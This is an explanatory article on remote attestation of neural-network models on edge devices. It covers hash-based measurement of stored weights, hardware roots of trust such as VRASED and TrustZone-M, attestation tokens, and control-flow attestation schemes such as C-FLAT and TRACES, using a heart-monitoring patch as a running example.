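# Remote attestation of neural network models on edge devices

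## What a remote verifier needs to know about a model on a device

Remote attestation is a security protocol in which one computer, the prover, sends another, the verifier, fresh and authenticated evidence of the software or data it holds. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document, describes a range of uses, including keeping compromised machines off a network and letting a bank's server refuse to deal with a system in an unknown state. The prover is sometimes an edge device, which is a sensor, robot, phone or other machine that processes data where they originate rather than in a data centre. If the device's main job is to run a neural network, a list of its installed software is not enough, because the verifier also needs to know whether the answers it receives come from the intended network.

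*ArrythML* (Nagarajan and Polachan, 2026) proposes a wearable patch that records an electrocardiogram (ECG) and checks it for irregular heartbeats on the device. The neural network was tested on an ESP32-S3, a cheap microcontroller (a small computer on one chip), where it takes up about 180 KB and needs 9 milliseconds per run. Local processing saves battery power by avoiding constant radio transmission, and it keeps the heart trace private. But a remote cardiologist who receives only the result "normal" has no trace to check it against, so she has to trust the patch.

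### What a deployed model consists of

The network on the patch runs under TensorFlow Lite Micro, a runtime library for very small devices (David, Duke and colleagues, *TensorFlow Lite Micro*, 2020). The developer supplies a model file that holds the weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training, and the graph, which is the list of operations to perform on them. The library goes through the graph in order. For each operation, it calls a matching function in the device's program and keeps the intermediate results in a reserved stretch of memory.

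In this design, the program code never changes, and the data in the model file determine which operations run and where their weights come from. David and colleagues chose this design so that developers could easily update models in the field, but an attacker can also alter the model file to change what the device computes. Attestation that checks only the program code would miss this change.

The result also depends on steps outside the model file. The library reads its input from memory, so the application has to read the sensor and prepare the signal. On the patch, it finds the tall spikes in the trace, called R peaks, and cuts the trace from one peak to the next. A decision rule is also applied after the network runs. Nagarajan and Polachan use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. They trained it only on normal heartbeats, so it reproduces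 abnormal ones badly. The patch flags a segment when the reconstruction error reaches θ = μ + σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the error on normal segments. Raising θ far enough would stop the patch from reporting arrhythmias without changing any of the network's weights.

Larger devices add an accelerator, a processor for neural network arithmetic, which may be a graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processing unit (NPU). Arm's *ExecuTorch deployment components*, a guide to one such board, shows the same division as on the patch, with the graph, weights and metadata in one file and a separate program that loads the file and calls the NPU or the CPU. To run work on a GPU, the CPU launches kernels, which are programs it sends to the GPU (unrelated to operating system kernels). Each launch also includes settings for the number of threads. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues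 (2026) point out in *WarpGuard* that changing those settings can silently alter the computation, and that the GPU runtime does not check whether the kernel it sends is the intended one.

There is no settled way yet to describe all these parts to a verifier. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes separate fields for the model's weights and architecture, its computational graph, its input policy and the software it depends on. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard, and the February version was due to expire in August 2026. The proposed fields would describe much of what a device has, but not what the device did with it on a given occasion.

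### Four claims behind one result

When the cardiologist relies on "normal", she relies on four claims at once, and people who write about attested models easily run them together.

1. The stored-weights claim: the device's memory holds the intended weights. It fails if somebody overwrites the model file.
2. The weights-in-use claim: inference reads those weights and no others. It fails if an intact copy sits in flash memory, where a check will find it, while the network runs from an altered copy elsewhere.
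3. The operations claim: the intended operations ran, all of them, in the intended order. It fails if an attacker skips a layer or swaps one kernel for another.
4. The output claim: the reported result came from that run. It fails if malware lets the model finish and then replaces "abnormal" with "normal", or sends yesterday's result again.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. The gap between stored weights and weights in use is a practical concern. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which studies large language models on consumer devices, explicitly plans for an attacker who presents the genuine model during checks and runs a different one the rest of the time. The operations claim implies nothing about weights, because two networks of the same shape go through the same layers in the same order, whatever their weights. A device can also produce a valid signature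 on an output without showing the verifier which model produced it.

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for verifiable inference on microcontrollers, lists the ways a false result can reach a verifier. Somebody may forge the result without running the model or produce it on another device, and either makes the output claim false. The right device may use a different model, which makes the weights-in-use claim false. The run may also be incomplete or execute different code, which makes the operations claim false. The list has no separate item for altered weights in storage, which matter only if inference later reads them.

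The verifier also needs to know where the input came from, because a faithful run on an old recording of a healthy heart would satisfy all four claims if they were read loosely. Kiri and colleagues address this by putting the code that reads the sensor inside the function whose execution they attest. The verifier can then check that the input came from the physical interface without seeing it, which matters for a medical device because the input is patient data.

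### One challenge and one response

In the basic exchange, the hospital's server (the verifier) checks only whether the patch (the prover) still stores the right weights.

1. The server sends a nonce, a random value that it has never used before.
2. A small protected part of the patch, the root of trust, reads the memory that holds the weights and computes their hash. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. Changing one weight gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to find other weights that give the same one. This hash is the measurement.
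3. The root of trust signs the nonce and the hash together. A signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check.
4. The server checks the signature, checks that the nonce is its own, and compares the hash with a reference value, the hash of the weights that the manufacturer released.

The patch returns Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ H(*W*)), where *k* is the secret key, *n* the nonce, *W* the weights, H the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". A message authentication code, for which both sides hold the same secret key, is a common alternative to the signature (*SoK*, a survey of defences for running programs; Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024).

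The nonce stops malware from recording one good answer and replaying it for years. The key matters even more, because the hash of the right weights need not be secret and any program that has it can send it. The verifier can therefore trust the answer only if it knows what computed the hash, so the root of trust must keep the key out of reach of ordinary software. Ammar and colleagues divide the root of trust's work into measuring the system, storing the secret and signing the report.

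Devices protect their root of trust in different ways. In *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck reviewed 110 publications from 2020 to 2025 and found a clear move towards hybrid designs, which combine software with security features that ordinary chips already have. The most important of these features is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the device's ordinary software cannot read or change. On Arm microcontrollers the TEE is TrustZone-M, which divides the chip into a Secure World for keys and attestation code and a Normal World for everything else.

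The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must behave correctly for the evidence to be true, and it varies widely between designs. Kiri and colleagues keep the inference code out of the Secure World because it is large and may well contain bugs. In *TZ-LLM* (2025), which protects language models from theft, the TCB includes the TEE's operating system, its NPU driver, the inference framework and the NPU hardware. Lindenmeier and colleagues trust the device's main operating system, the GPU drivers and Nvidia's whole runtime stack. Their evidence can be excellent against a flaw in the robot's application, but they did not set out to detect an attacker who controls the operating system.

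If every check passes, the server has good evidence only for the stored-weights claim. As Birkholz and colleagues explain, a nonce shows that the device *signed* the evidence recently. The device may have taken the measurement long before, for example at start-up, and kept it until somebody asked for it. Two extensions of the protocol add evidence about execution. Control-flow attestation reports the path that a program took while running, and a proof of execution is signed evidence that a particular function ran to the end and gave a particular output.

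No version of the protocol establishes that the intended model works well. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and here "good" means the same as the reference. Nagarajan and Polachan's best arrhythmia detector found only 84% of the abnormal segments, even after they had removed ambiguous cases from their test data, so a patch could satisfy all four claims and still miss the other 16%. If someone planted a fault in the model before the manufacturer computed the reference value, the hash will still match. It will also match when an attacker crafts inputs to fool the network, because the model itself is unchanged. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works. About a third of the attack papers it covers involve such inputs, but it found no defence paper that dealt with them.

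### Who might interfere

Almost every design is meant to defend against malware in the device's ordinary software. The malware arrives over the network through a bug, takes over the application and perhaps the operating system, and can then read and write all the memory that hardware does not protect. It can alter weights, skip operations and forge outputs. It can also refuse to answer, which attestation cannot prevent, so a sensible verifier treats a missing response as a failure.

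A reseller or an owner has physical access to the device, so they may not need to exploit a bug to attack the model. Zhang and colleagues describe a reseller who replaces the manufacturer's language model with an unauthorised one, after which the buyer blames the manufacturer for whatever the device does. An owner may also have a motive, and Birkholz and colleagues name the customer as a possible attacker when a manufacturer wants to keep a model secret. Their concern is theft, as it is in much of the research on protecting models. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that half of the defences they reviewed address intellectual property. But keeping a model secret does not by itself give a remote verifier evidence that the device ran it.

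Attackers with physical access can usefully be divided by how far they go. *PARseL* (2023), an attestation design for small devices, separates an attacker who uses the ordinary programming interfaces, for example by connecting to the debug port or swapping the memory card, from one who opens the hardware and probes it. Attestation can handle a swapped card if the programming interfaces do not expose the secret key, but it does not necessarily withstand probing. Kiri and colleagues exclude fault injection, side channels (such as leaks through power use or timing) and invasive hardware modification, and *TZ-LLM* excludes physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not encrypt it. These exclusions are standard in the field, but they are easier to accept for a patch that a patient wants to work than for a device whose owner gains from a false reading.

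### Three classes of device

What a root of trust can observe depends on the hardware that does the arithmetic.

The simplest case is a microcontroller that runs inference on its own CPU. According to David and colleagues, such a chip typically costs less than a few dollars, may draw only a few milliwatts, and has at most about a megabyte of working memory and a few megabytes of flash. Kiri and colleagues built their prototype on a board of this class with TrustZone-M, the NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q. The secure memory on such chips amounts to tens of kilobytes, and even compact models need far more, so the whole network can't be put in the Secure World, which would have been simpler. The advantage of these chips is that the CPU that computes the hash can also read the weights and execute every operation.

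An embedded CPU-GPU board splits work between two processors, so a record of the CPU's execution does not reveal which code the GPU loaded or what that code did. Lindenmeier and colleagues use the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, and their example is a robot whose CPU chooses a model to suit the surroundings and launches it on the GPU, where thousands of threads run at once in groups of 32. Checking that the software is approved is not sufficient, because an attacker could make the CPU launch a different model that the manufacturer had supplied for another task. Every hash would still match a reference value, but the model might output "no obstacle" for most of what the camera sees, and the robot would keep moving.

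The hardest case is a chip with a closed NPU, where outsiders can neither inspect the firmware nor add measurement code to it. *NPU attestation*, a practitioner's note on Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs, lists what a verifier would want from such a chip: the identity of the NPU and its firmware, the driver, the hash of the loaded model, the preprocessing, and a fresh signed statement tying these together. According to the note, current machines supply the first two well and the model's hash only in part, because a hash of the file on disk rarely matches what is in the NPU's memory. They supply almost nothing of the rest. This is one practitioner's assessment, but the problem also extends beyond laptops. NXP's conference slides, *Flexible Deployment of PyTorch Models on MCU Class Devices*, describe microcontrollers with small NPUs. On such a chip, the CPU may be easy to attest while the network runs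 on the NPU.

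## Measuring stored weights on a microcontroller

On a microcontroller that runs inference on its own CPU, a program can hash every byte of the weights, but malware may run on the same CPU. The design must therefore ensure that only the genuine measuring program can produce a valid answer, and that this program reads the memory the verifier asked about.

### From request to response

*Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) presented VRASED, an attestation design for very small chips. VRASED adds three things to the MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller from Texas Instruments: an attestation program and a secret key in read-only memory (ROM), which no software can change, and a small circuit that monitors the processor. If the heart patch used this design, an exchange with the hospital's server would go as follows.

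1. The server sends a nonce. The patch's ordinary software writes it to a fixed place in memory and jumps to the first instruction of the attestation program.
2. The attestation program derives a one-time key from the secret key and the nonce.
3. With that key, it computes a keyed hash over a range of memory. It writes the result over the nonce and hands control back to the ordinary software.
4. The ordinary software sends the result to the server. The server holds the same secret key and a copy of what the memory should contain, so it repeats the computation and compares the two results.

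The response is HMAC(KDF(*K*, *n*), *M*), where *K* is the secret key, *n* the nonce and *M* the contents of the memory range. KDF is a key derivation function, which makes a new key from *K* and *n*. HMAC is a standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function.

A root of trust that signs a hash of the weights can compute the hash once, store it and sign it again for each new nonce. In VRASED, the nonce determines the hash key, so the program has to reread the whole memory range for every request. The server also needs a full copy of the expected memory, whereas a signed hash would require only a short reference value.

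The patch's ordinary software handles both the incoming request and the outgoing response. Malware there cannot forge a response without *K*, but it could try to have the wrong memory measured. *SMART* (2012), by El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, describes an older design of the same kind, in which the verifier chooses the start and end addresses and the attestation program includes both in the HMAC. If the HMAC left out the addresses, malware could substitute a range that holds a clean copy of the weights, and the response would look valid.

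Each attestation request takes up the device's time, so anyone on the network could keep it busy by sending repeated requests. VRASED has an optional check that a request came from the real server.

### Guarding the key and the code that uses it

To keep *K* away from malware, VRASED's monitoring circuit enforces this rule:

G { ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ R_en ∧ (D_addr ∈ KR) → reset }

PC, the program counter, is the address of the instruction the processor is executing. CR is the region that holds the attestation program, and KR is the region that holds the key. R_en is on when the processor reads memory, D_addr is the address it reads, and G means "at all times". The formula means that the chip resets at once if an instruction from outside the attestation program reads the key.

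Because this rule makes access depend on where an instruction sits, an attacker may try to reuse the attestation program's own instructions. In return-oriented programming, an attacker strings together fragments of code already on the device by changing the addresses to which functions return. A jump into the middle of the attestation program might skip the code that reads the weights and land on the code that uses the key. SMART and VRASED reset the chip if execution enters the program anywhere but its first instruction or leaves it anywhere but its last.

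The attestation program also has to run without interruption. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor pause and run another routine, which malware can supply. Partway through a hash, that routine could read values derived from *K* that the attestation program had left in the processor's registers. It could also hide altered weights from the hash. If the altered weights are in the second half of the range and the program has hashed only the first half, the routine could copy them to the first half, which the program will not read again, and restore the original bytes in the second.

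El Defrawy and colleagues designed the attestation program to disable interrupts when it started. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues later found that interrupts are not disabled instantly, and one that arrives during the short delay could expose the key. In VRASED, any interrupt during attestation resets the chip. So does direct memory access (DMA), in which a separate controller copies memory without the processor, because malware could use the controller to move weights during the hash. El Defrawy and colleagues had assumed that the device could turn DMA off.

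Traces of the key may remain in RAM after the attestation program finishes. VRASED reserves part of the RAM for that program alone. In SMART, the program erases its temporary data, and the hardware wipes the memory after every reset in case a power failure stopped the program before it could do so.

Because of these protections, the patch cannot respond to the timer for its next heart sample while it is hashing.

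### Time limits, added circuits and TrustZone-M

Many older chips cannot store a secret that their own software can't read. SWATT, a scheme from 2004, relies on a time limit instead of a secret. The verifier sends a nonce that determines a pseudorandom order of memory addresses, and the device computes a checksum over its memory in that order. Malware can hide altered bytes only by testing each address and redirecting reads of those bytes to a clean copy. These tests delay every step. If the checksum code is already as fast as possible, the total delay is long enough for the verifier to detect.

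*On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) presents attacks on SWATT and related schemes. One general attack compresses the device's genuine code, which frees memory for malware to hide in. Another uses a rootkit (malware that conceals itself) built by return-oriented programming. An attacker who only wants to change a few weights needs very little hiding space, because they only have to keep the original values of those bytes.

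Timing checks also depend on what else the device can communicate with. El Defrawy and colleagues point out that these schemes assume "adversarial silence", meaning the device gets no help from a faster machine during the check. They also need a direct link between verifier and device, since delays on a longer route could hide the time malware adds. A patch that reports over the internet satisfies neither condition. Wegscheider and colleagues found that software-only attestation is still relevant for legacy devices and the smallest microcontrollers, where there may be no alternative.

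The circuits in SMART and VRASED remove the need for a time limit, and they are small. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues tested VRASED on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable logic. It needed 122 more lookup tables (6.6%), the FPGA's basic logic elements, and 37 more registers (5.4%) than the unmodified processor. The attestation program and key took about 4.5 KB of ROM, and the reserved working memory took 2.3 KB of RAM. Measuring 4 KB took 3.6 million clock cycles, or 450 milliseconds at 8 MHz.

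In the comparison, SMART needed 9.2 million cycles for the same amount of memory. Sancus, which is implemented entirely in hardware, needed only 1.3 million, but its circuit used twelve times as many additional lookup tables as VRASED's.

VRASED's main advantage over SMART is its formal verification. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote the circuit's rules in temporal logic, as in the formula above, and used a model checker to search every state the circuit can reach for a violation. The search took 0.28 seconds on a desktop computer. They then proved that these rules, together with an HMAC program that other researchers had already verified, imply that the whole attestation is secure. The proof assumes that the processor follows its specification and that the compiler translates the program correctly, and it does not cover physical attacks.

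A company that buys finished microcontrollers cannot add a circuit to them, but on chips with TrustZone-M it can put the key and the attestation program in the Secure World. As Kiri and colleagues explain, ordinary software can enter the Secure World only at entry points that the secure firmware has set up. This restriction protects a whole set of services in the way that VRASED's entry rule protects one program.

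Trusted Firmware-M is open-source firmware for this purpose. It follows Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA), which defines the token that the device sends back. The PSA token is a kind of Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a signed list of claims in a format specified by the IETF. The claims include the device's identity, the verifier's nonce, measurements of the installed software, and the device's security state, such as whether debugging is enabled. The common format lets one verification service check devices from different manufacturers.

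A measurement taken at boot is as old as the device's last restart, whereas VRASED measures the memory when it receives a request. *Enhancing the Security Posture of IoT*, a poster by Meier and Pal from the US National Security Agency's research laboratory, shows the usual boot-time sequence on a Cortex-M33, an Arm processor core with TrustZone-M. The bootloader, the program that starts the device, generates the claims at boot and stores them in secure memory. When a request arrives, the attestation service puts the claims in a token. Veraison, a separate verification service, checks the signature and compares the claims with reference values. Meier and Pal list attestation at run time as future work.

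The trusted software is also much larger. STMicroelectronics' Secure Manager, a commercial counterpart to Trusted Firmware-M, takes up 360 KB of flash and 140 KB of RAM, according to *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025). The company supplies it in encrypted form, so developers have little control over how it works. TrustZone-M is the practical choice for most products, because I/O drivers and existing chips will matter more to them than a formal proof. However, VRASED gives much stronger grounds for trusting the measurement.

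### How the weights enter the measurement

Tools for small devices often turn a trained network into an array of bytes, which the developer compiles into the program as a constant. The weights are then stored in flash next to the code, and the root of trust can hash them the same way it hashes the code.

The measured memory range must include the weights and the patch's decision threshold θ as well as the code. Some products store the model in external flash, a separate memory chip that the measuring program must also be able to read. Working memory is harder to check because the network's intermediate results change with every heartbeat, so no fixed reference value can match them.

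The simplest method is to hash the whole firmware image, including the code, graph, weights and threshold. Any changed byte causes a mismatch, but the server cannot distinguish an altered weight from a new radio driver. With separate hashes for the program and the model, the server can identify which one changed, and the manufacturer can release a new model without changing the reference value for the code.

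A legitimate update changes the hash just as an attack does, so every new model needs a new reference value. *CASU* (2022) describes an update scheme for small devices that uses VRASED to check new software before installation. The device runs the attestation program over the software and installs it only if the result matches an authentication token in the update request.

After a model update, the server must stop accepting the old reference value. Otherwise, an attacker can reinstall a retired model, perhaps one with a known weakness, and pass every check. The server also needs a record of which version each patch should hold, because some patches will be offline when the update goes out.

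### One token for the device and one for the model

The standard PSA token has no separate place for a model's details. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices*, from a team at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, proposes a "dual attestation" design that adds a second token for them. The chip maker's key signs the PSA token, and a key from the device manufacturer or another party signs the model token. The model token's claims include the model's hash, version and source. It also contains the verifier's challenge and a hash of the PSA token, which ties the two tokens together.

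The tests ran on an STM32H573, a 250 MHz Cortex-M33 microcontroller with a hash engine, and used autoencoders that detect machine faults by sound. The PSA token was 547 bytes and took about 15.2 milliseconds to generate. The two tokens together were 1,084 bytes and took 27.8 milliseconds.

The 27.8 millisecond figure does not include the time needed to hash the weights on the device. The team instead used a hash that the manufacturer had computed and stored there during provisioning, when it loaded the keys and software. If malware later changed the weights, the token would still contain the hash of the original weights. The team considers a stored hash suitable for models whose weights do not change at run time, but an attacker could change them anyway. Secure boot reduces the risk because the device checks the firmware image, including the model, each time it starts, but it does not detect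 changes made after that check.

The device can instead hash the model when the request arrives, which the team also measured. The Secure Manager processes the model in 12 KB chunks through a buffer that it shares with the ordinary application. If the ordinary application copies the chunks into the buffer, malware could copy in the original model while inference uses another one. A root of trust that reads the flash directly, as VRASED does, avoids this problem.

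The model token can also describe the network's architecture layer by layer, but this makes the token considerably larger and attestation slower. For the team's autoencoder, the token grew to 9,468 bytes with text labels, or 4,218 bytes with numeric ones. Attestation could then take up to six times as long as inference, which the team assumed takes 15 to 20 milliseconds. For MobileNetV1, a common image network, the description alone would be about 55 KB.

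This description adds little when the server already has a reference hash of the model file, because the file contains the graph. It is more useful in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data. Training legitimately changes each device's weights, so there is no manufacturer's hash to compare them with. The server can still check that the architecture is the agreed one and that the weights it receives match the hash in the token.

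### How long hashing takes

The time to hash a model is

*t* = *N* × *c* / *f*

where *N* is the number of bytes, *c* the number of clock cycles per byte and *f* the clock rate in cycles per second.

Kiri and colleagues tested a small image classifier of 76.375 KB on a Cortex-M33 at 110 MHz. Oryx Embedded's *Crypto Benchmark on STM32L5 MCU* gives hashing speeds for a closely related chip with the same core and clock rate. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, ran at 1.553 MB per second in software and 51.282 MB per second on the hash engine. Dividing the clock rate by these speeds gives about 71 and 2.1 cycles per byte. In software, the model would take

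76,375 × 70.8 / 110,000,000 ≈ 0.049 seconds,

or about 49 milliseconds. With the hash engine, the same calculation gives 1.5 milliseconds. The table applies the formula to SMART and VRASED as well, with cycles per byte worked out from their published timings.

| Implementation | Clock rate | Cycles per byte | Time for 76,375 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART (HMAC with SHA-1) | 8 MHz | 2,248 | 21 s |
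| VRASED (HMAC with SHA-256) | 8 MHz | 879 | 8.4 s |
| Cortex-M33, software SHA-256 | 110 MHz | 71 | 49 ms |
| Cortex-M33, hash engine | 110 MHz | 2.1 | 1.5 ms |

The times for SMART and VRASED are only illustrations, because the model would not fit in the 64 KB that the MSP430's 16-bit addresses cover. They still show why a method that works well for a few kilobytes of code may be too slow for a neural network, especially if the device must ignore interrupts during the measurement. The Cortex-M33 times leave out any extra delay in reading the weights from flash.

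One run of Kiri and colleagues' classifier takes about 1,162 milliseconds, and hashing its weights in software would add about 4% to that time. Hashing would add proportionally more for the heart patch. Its 180 KB network would take about 116 milliseconds to hash at the Cortex-M33's software speed, compared with 9 milliseconds for one run on the patch's own chip.

Signing may also take longer than hashing. On the same chip, Oryx Embedded measured 141 milliseconds for a common type of signature, 256-bit ECDSA, in software and 46 milliseconds with hardware acceleration. An HMAC avoids this delay because it needs only a little more hashing, but the verifier then has to keep a copy of each device's secret key.

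### What a matching hash proves

A valid response with a matching hash proves that the stored weights were correct when the root of trust hashed them. Malware could change them before the next measurement, and a device with an accelerator may run the network from a separate copy. Even on a microcontroller without an accelerator, the inference library finds the model through an address in working memory, and malware that changes this address can make the library use other weights.

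## Recording the control flow of a microcontroller program

Besides the address that the inference library uses to find its model, a program keeps addresses in working memory that determine which code runs next. When one function calls another, the processor needs the address where the first function should resume, and it often saves this return address next to the called function's data. If the called function then copies in a radio message longer than the space reserved for it, the excess may overwrite the return address, and the function will return to an address chosen by the sender. The same kind of error can change a stored address that the program uses for a later jump or call.

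An attacker who controls these addresses can use return-oriented programming, which needs no new code and so works even on chips that cannot execute instructions from data memory. On the heart patch, a redirected return might skip the network and go straight to the instructions that report "normal". The flash memory would still contain exactly what the manufacturer released, so its hash would match the reference value.

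### One hash for the whole path

*C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) introduced control-flow attestation to detect such attacks. It supplements the usual hash of the program's code with a hash of the path the program took. If the heart patch used C-FLAT, an exchange with the hospital's server would go as follows.

1. In advance, the server builds the program's control-flow graph, which is a map of its straight-line blocks of code and the permitted jumps between them. It also computes the hash that each permitted path would produce.
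2. The server sends a nonce and the name of the function to run.
3. The patch runs the function. At every branch (a jump, call or return), the program hands control to a measurement engine in the Secure World, which adds the block just completed to a running hash.
4. When the function ends, the engine signs the final hash together with the nonce.
5. The server checks the signature and looks for the hash among those it computed in advance.

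The engine updates the running hash with this rule:

*H*ᵢ = Hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, *N*ᵢ)

*N*ᵢ identifies the *i*-th block on the path, and *H*₀ is zero. If the program goes through blocks A, B and D, the engine computes *H*₁ = Hash(0, A), then *H*₂ = Hash(*H*₁, B), then *H*₃ = Hash(*H*₂, D). Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so the short value *H*₃ identifies the whole path and would be different if the program had skipped B or visited it after D.

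To record a program's branches, a tool first has to modify the program, a step known as instrumentation. C-FLAT's tool replaces every branch with a jump to a short routine. The routine works out the original branch's destination, passes the branch's source and destination to the measurement engine, and then continues at that destination. This routine is in the Normal World, so malware that could rewrite the program could also remove the calls to it. The server therefore still needs a hash of the program memory to confirm that the instrumented code is intact.

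### Loops and function calls

A loop can make the number of valid hashes unmanageable. Suppose the patch looks for possible peaks by comparing each sample of the heart trace with a fixed level. Block A prepares the data, block B checks whether any samples remain, and block C compares the next sample with the level. The program then goes to D to mark the sample or to E to leave it unmarked, and from either block it returns to B. When no samples remain, it goes from B to F.

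With two samples, the program can take D twice, E twice, D then E, or E then D. A single chained hash has a different final value for each of these four paths. Every further sample doubles the number of paths, so *k* samples give 2ᵏ valid hashes. The server cannot compute them all in advance, even for a short heart trace.

C-FLAT avoids this by treating the loop as a separate program. When execution reaches B, the engine saves the hash computed so far and starts a new chain from zero for each iteration. Every iteration through D produces the hash *h*_D, and every iteration through E produces *h*_E. The engine counts how often each occurs. After the loop, it resumes the main chain from the saved hash.

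If the patch marks two of three samples, the report contains the main hash and the records ⟨*h*_D, 2⟩ and ⟨*h*_E, 1⟩. The server needs reference values for only three hashes, and it can check that the two counts add up to three.

| Samples | Valid hashes with a single chain | Loop hashes with separate records | Possible pairs of counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 11 |
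| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2 | 101 |

However, the counts do not preserve the order of the iterations, so marking the first two samples and marking the last two produce identical reports. The order may not matter for peaks, but it would matter for a library that runs a network's layers in a loop.

Separate records also help less when the loop body is complicated. Ten if/else choices in a row allow 1,024 paths through a single iteration, and the report needs a record for each path the program takes. Nested loops have their own chains. Each record also includes the hash from just before the loop, so the server can tell at which stage the program entered the loop.

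Function calls cause a different problem because the control-flow graph contains a return path to every place that calls a function. If the patch calls the same filter function from two places, an attacker could enter it from one and return to the other using only jumps that are in the graph. C-FLAT numbers each call and its matching return during the analysis, and accepts only paths in which the numbers match.

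Chips with TrustZone-M were not yet on sale, so Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on a Raspberry Pi 2, which has a much more powerful processor than those chips. They used the control program of an open-source syringe pump, which has 13,000 instructions and 332 jumps in its control-flow graph. The record of the path was at most 1,179 bytes when the pump moved the syringe and 1,527 bytes when a user set the quantity. To build the list of valid hashes, they ran the program on a set of inputs instead of deriving every path from the graph. This worked for a simple pump, but a larger program may have legitimate paths that no test input reaches.

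The delay grew in proportion to the number of branches, from 1.2 seconds for a dose of 0.5 ml to 4.8 seconds for 2 ml. The measurement engine's computation caused between 72% and 80% of the delay, and switching between the two worlds caused most of the rest. At the flow rates Abera and colleagues considered typical, the pump takes an hour to deliver either dose, so recording added at most 0.13% to the delivery time. A neural network spends its time computing rather than waiting for a motor, so the same recording would slow it down far more.

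### Recording branches in hardware

*LO-FAT* (Dessouky, Zeitouni and colleagues, 2017) moves this work into circuits next to the processor. A "branch filter" reads the address and instruction that the processor executes in each clock cycle and picks out the jumps, calls and returns. For each one outside a loop, it sends the source and destination addresses to an engine that computes the standard hash function SHA-3. The engine can accept both 32-bit addresses in a single cycle. After nine address pairs it pauses for three cycles, and a small buffer holds any branches that arrive in the meantime.

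Inside a loop, LO-FAT records each iteration as a string of bits, with a 1 for a conditional branch the program took and a 0 for one it did not. This string serves as the address of a counter. If the counter is zero, the path is new, and the circuit sends the path's branches to the hash engine. Otherwise, the circuit only adds one to the counter.

The processor does not have to hash anything, switch to a Secure World or run extra instructions. The program needs no instrumentation, so there is no risk that an instrumentation tool misses a branch. Dessouky and colleagues simulated the design cycle by cycle on Pulpino, an open-source microcontroller, with code from programs that included the syringe pump, and found that the processor never had to wait.

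The circuits added about 20% to the microcontroller's logic. They also needed 49 blocks of memory, nearly all of them for the loop counters. With up to 16 branches per iteration and three levels of nested loops, the counters take up 1.5 megabits, or nearly 200 KB, which is more than the heart patch's whole network. A manufacturer can reduce this memory by tracking loops in less detail. But LO-FAT, like VRASED, requires a change to the chip.

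### A hash or a full log

Even with loop records, a verifier that receives a hash not on its list cannot tell whether the program was under attack or took a legitimate path that nobody had computed. The verifier also cannot tell from the hash where an attack began.

The alternative is to log the destinations themselves. The verifier can then replay the log against the program and accept a legitimate path even if it has not seen that path before. After an attack, the log shows which return or jump went to the wrong place, so the developers know what to repair. The disadvantage is that the log grows as the program runs, and the device has to store and send it.

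In *TRACES*, Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on the NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, the board that Kiri and colleagues used for inference. The instrumented program calls the Secure World only at branches whose destination is not clear from the code: conditional branches, returns and calls to an address held in a register. For a simple loop, it logs the destination once, along with the number of iterations.

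The effect of this shortcut depends on the program. A distance sensor's program made 1,015 jumps, calls and returns but produced a log of only 56 bytes. A program that searches an array made 3,225 and produced 12,900 bytes, because its loop contains further branches. Instrumentation increased the array search's run time from 0.6 to 13.4 milliseconds. Each branch therefore added about four bytes to the log and four microseconds to the run time. At this rate, logging a million branches would take an extra 4 seconds and produce 4 MB of data.

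The whole exchange took between 12.5 and 268 milliseconds longer than running the unmodified program, and transmission accounted for most of the added time. The prototype's serial link carries 921,600 bits per second, so at the usual ten bits per byte, the array search's log takes about 140 milliseconds to send. Hashing the same log would take about 8 milliseconds at the software SHA-256 speed that Oryx Embedded measured on a closely related chip. Shortening the log could therefore save considerably more time than adding a hash engine.

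Caulfield and colleagues also wanted to stop malware from withholding the evidence. The Secure World takes over when the program ends, when a timer expires or when the log fills its reserved memory. It signs and sends the log recorded so far, and blocks the ordinary software from continuing until the verifier replies. If the verifier finds an attack, it can order the device to shut down or to erase the affected program.

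However, a device without a connection stops working. This may be acceptable for a sensor that takes readings on request, but a heart patch would stop monitoring its wearer whenever the network failed. Caulfield and colleagues suggest a looser rule that lets the program run until the next timer signal, though this would give malware more time to act. By default, TRACES also disables the ordinary software's interrupts during a recorded run, which conflicts with real-time work.

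### Shorter logs

*OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2020) combines a log with a hash. It logs a single bit for a conditional branch, because there are only two possible paths, and the full address for a jump or call to an address that the program computes. Returns are frequent and would take up most of the log, so OAT records them in a chained hash instead.

The verifier can still reconstruct the path by following the log through the control-flow graph and keeping its own list of calls that have not yet returned. This list determines where each return should go, so the verifier can compute the chained hash itself, without a list of valid paths, and compare it with the device's value.

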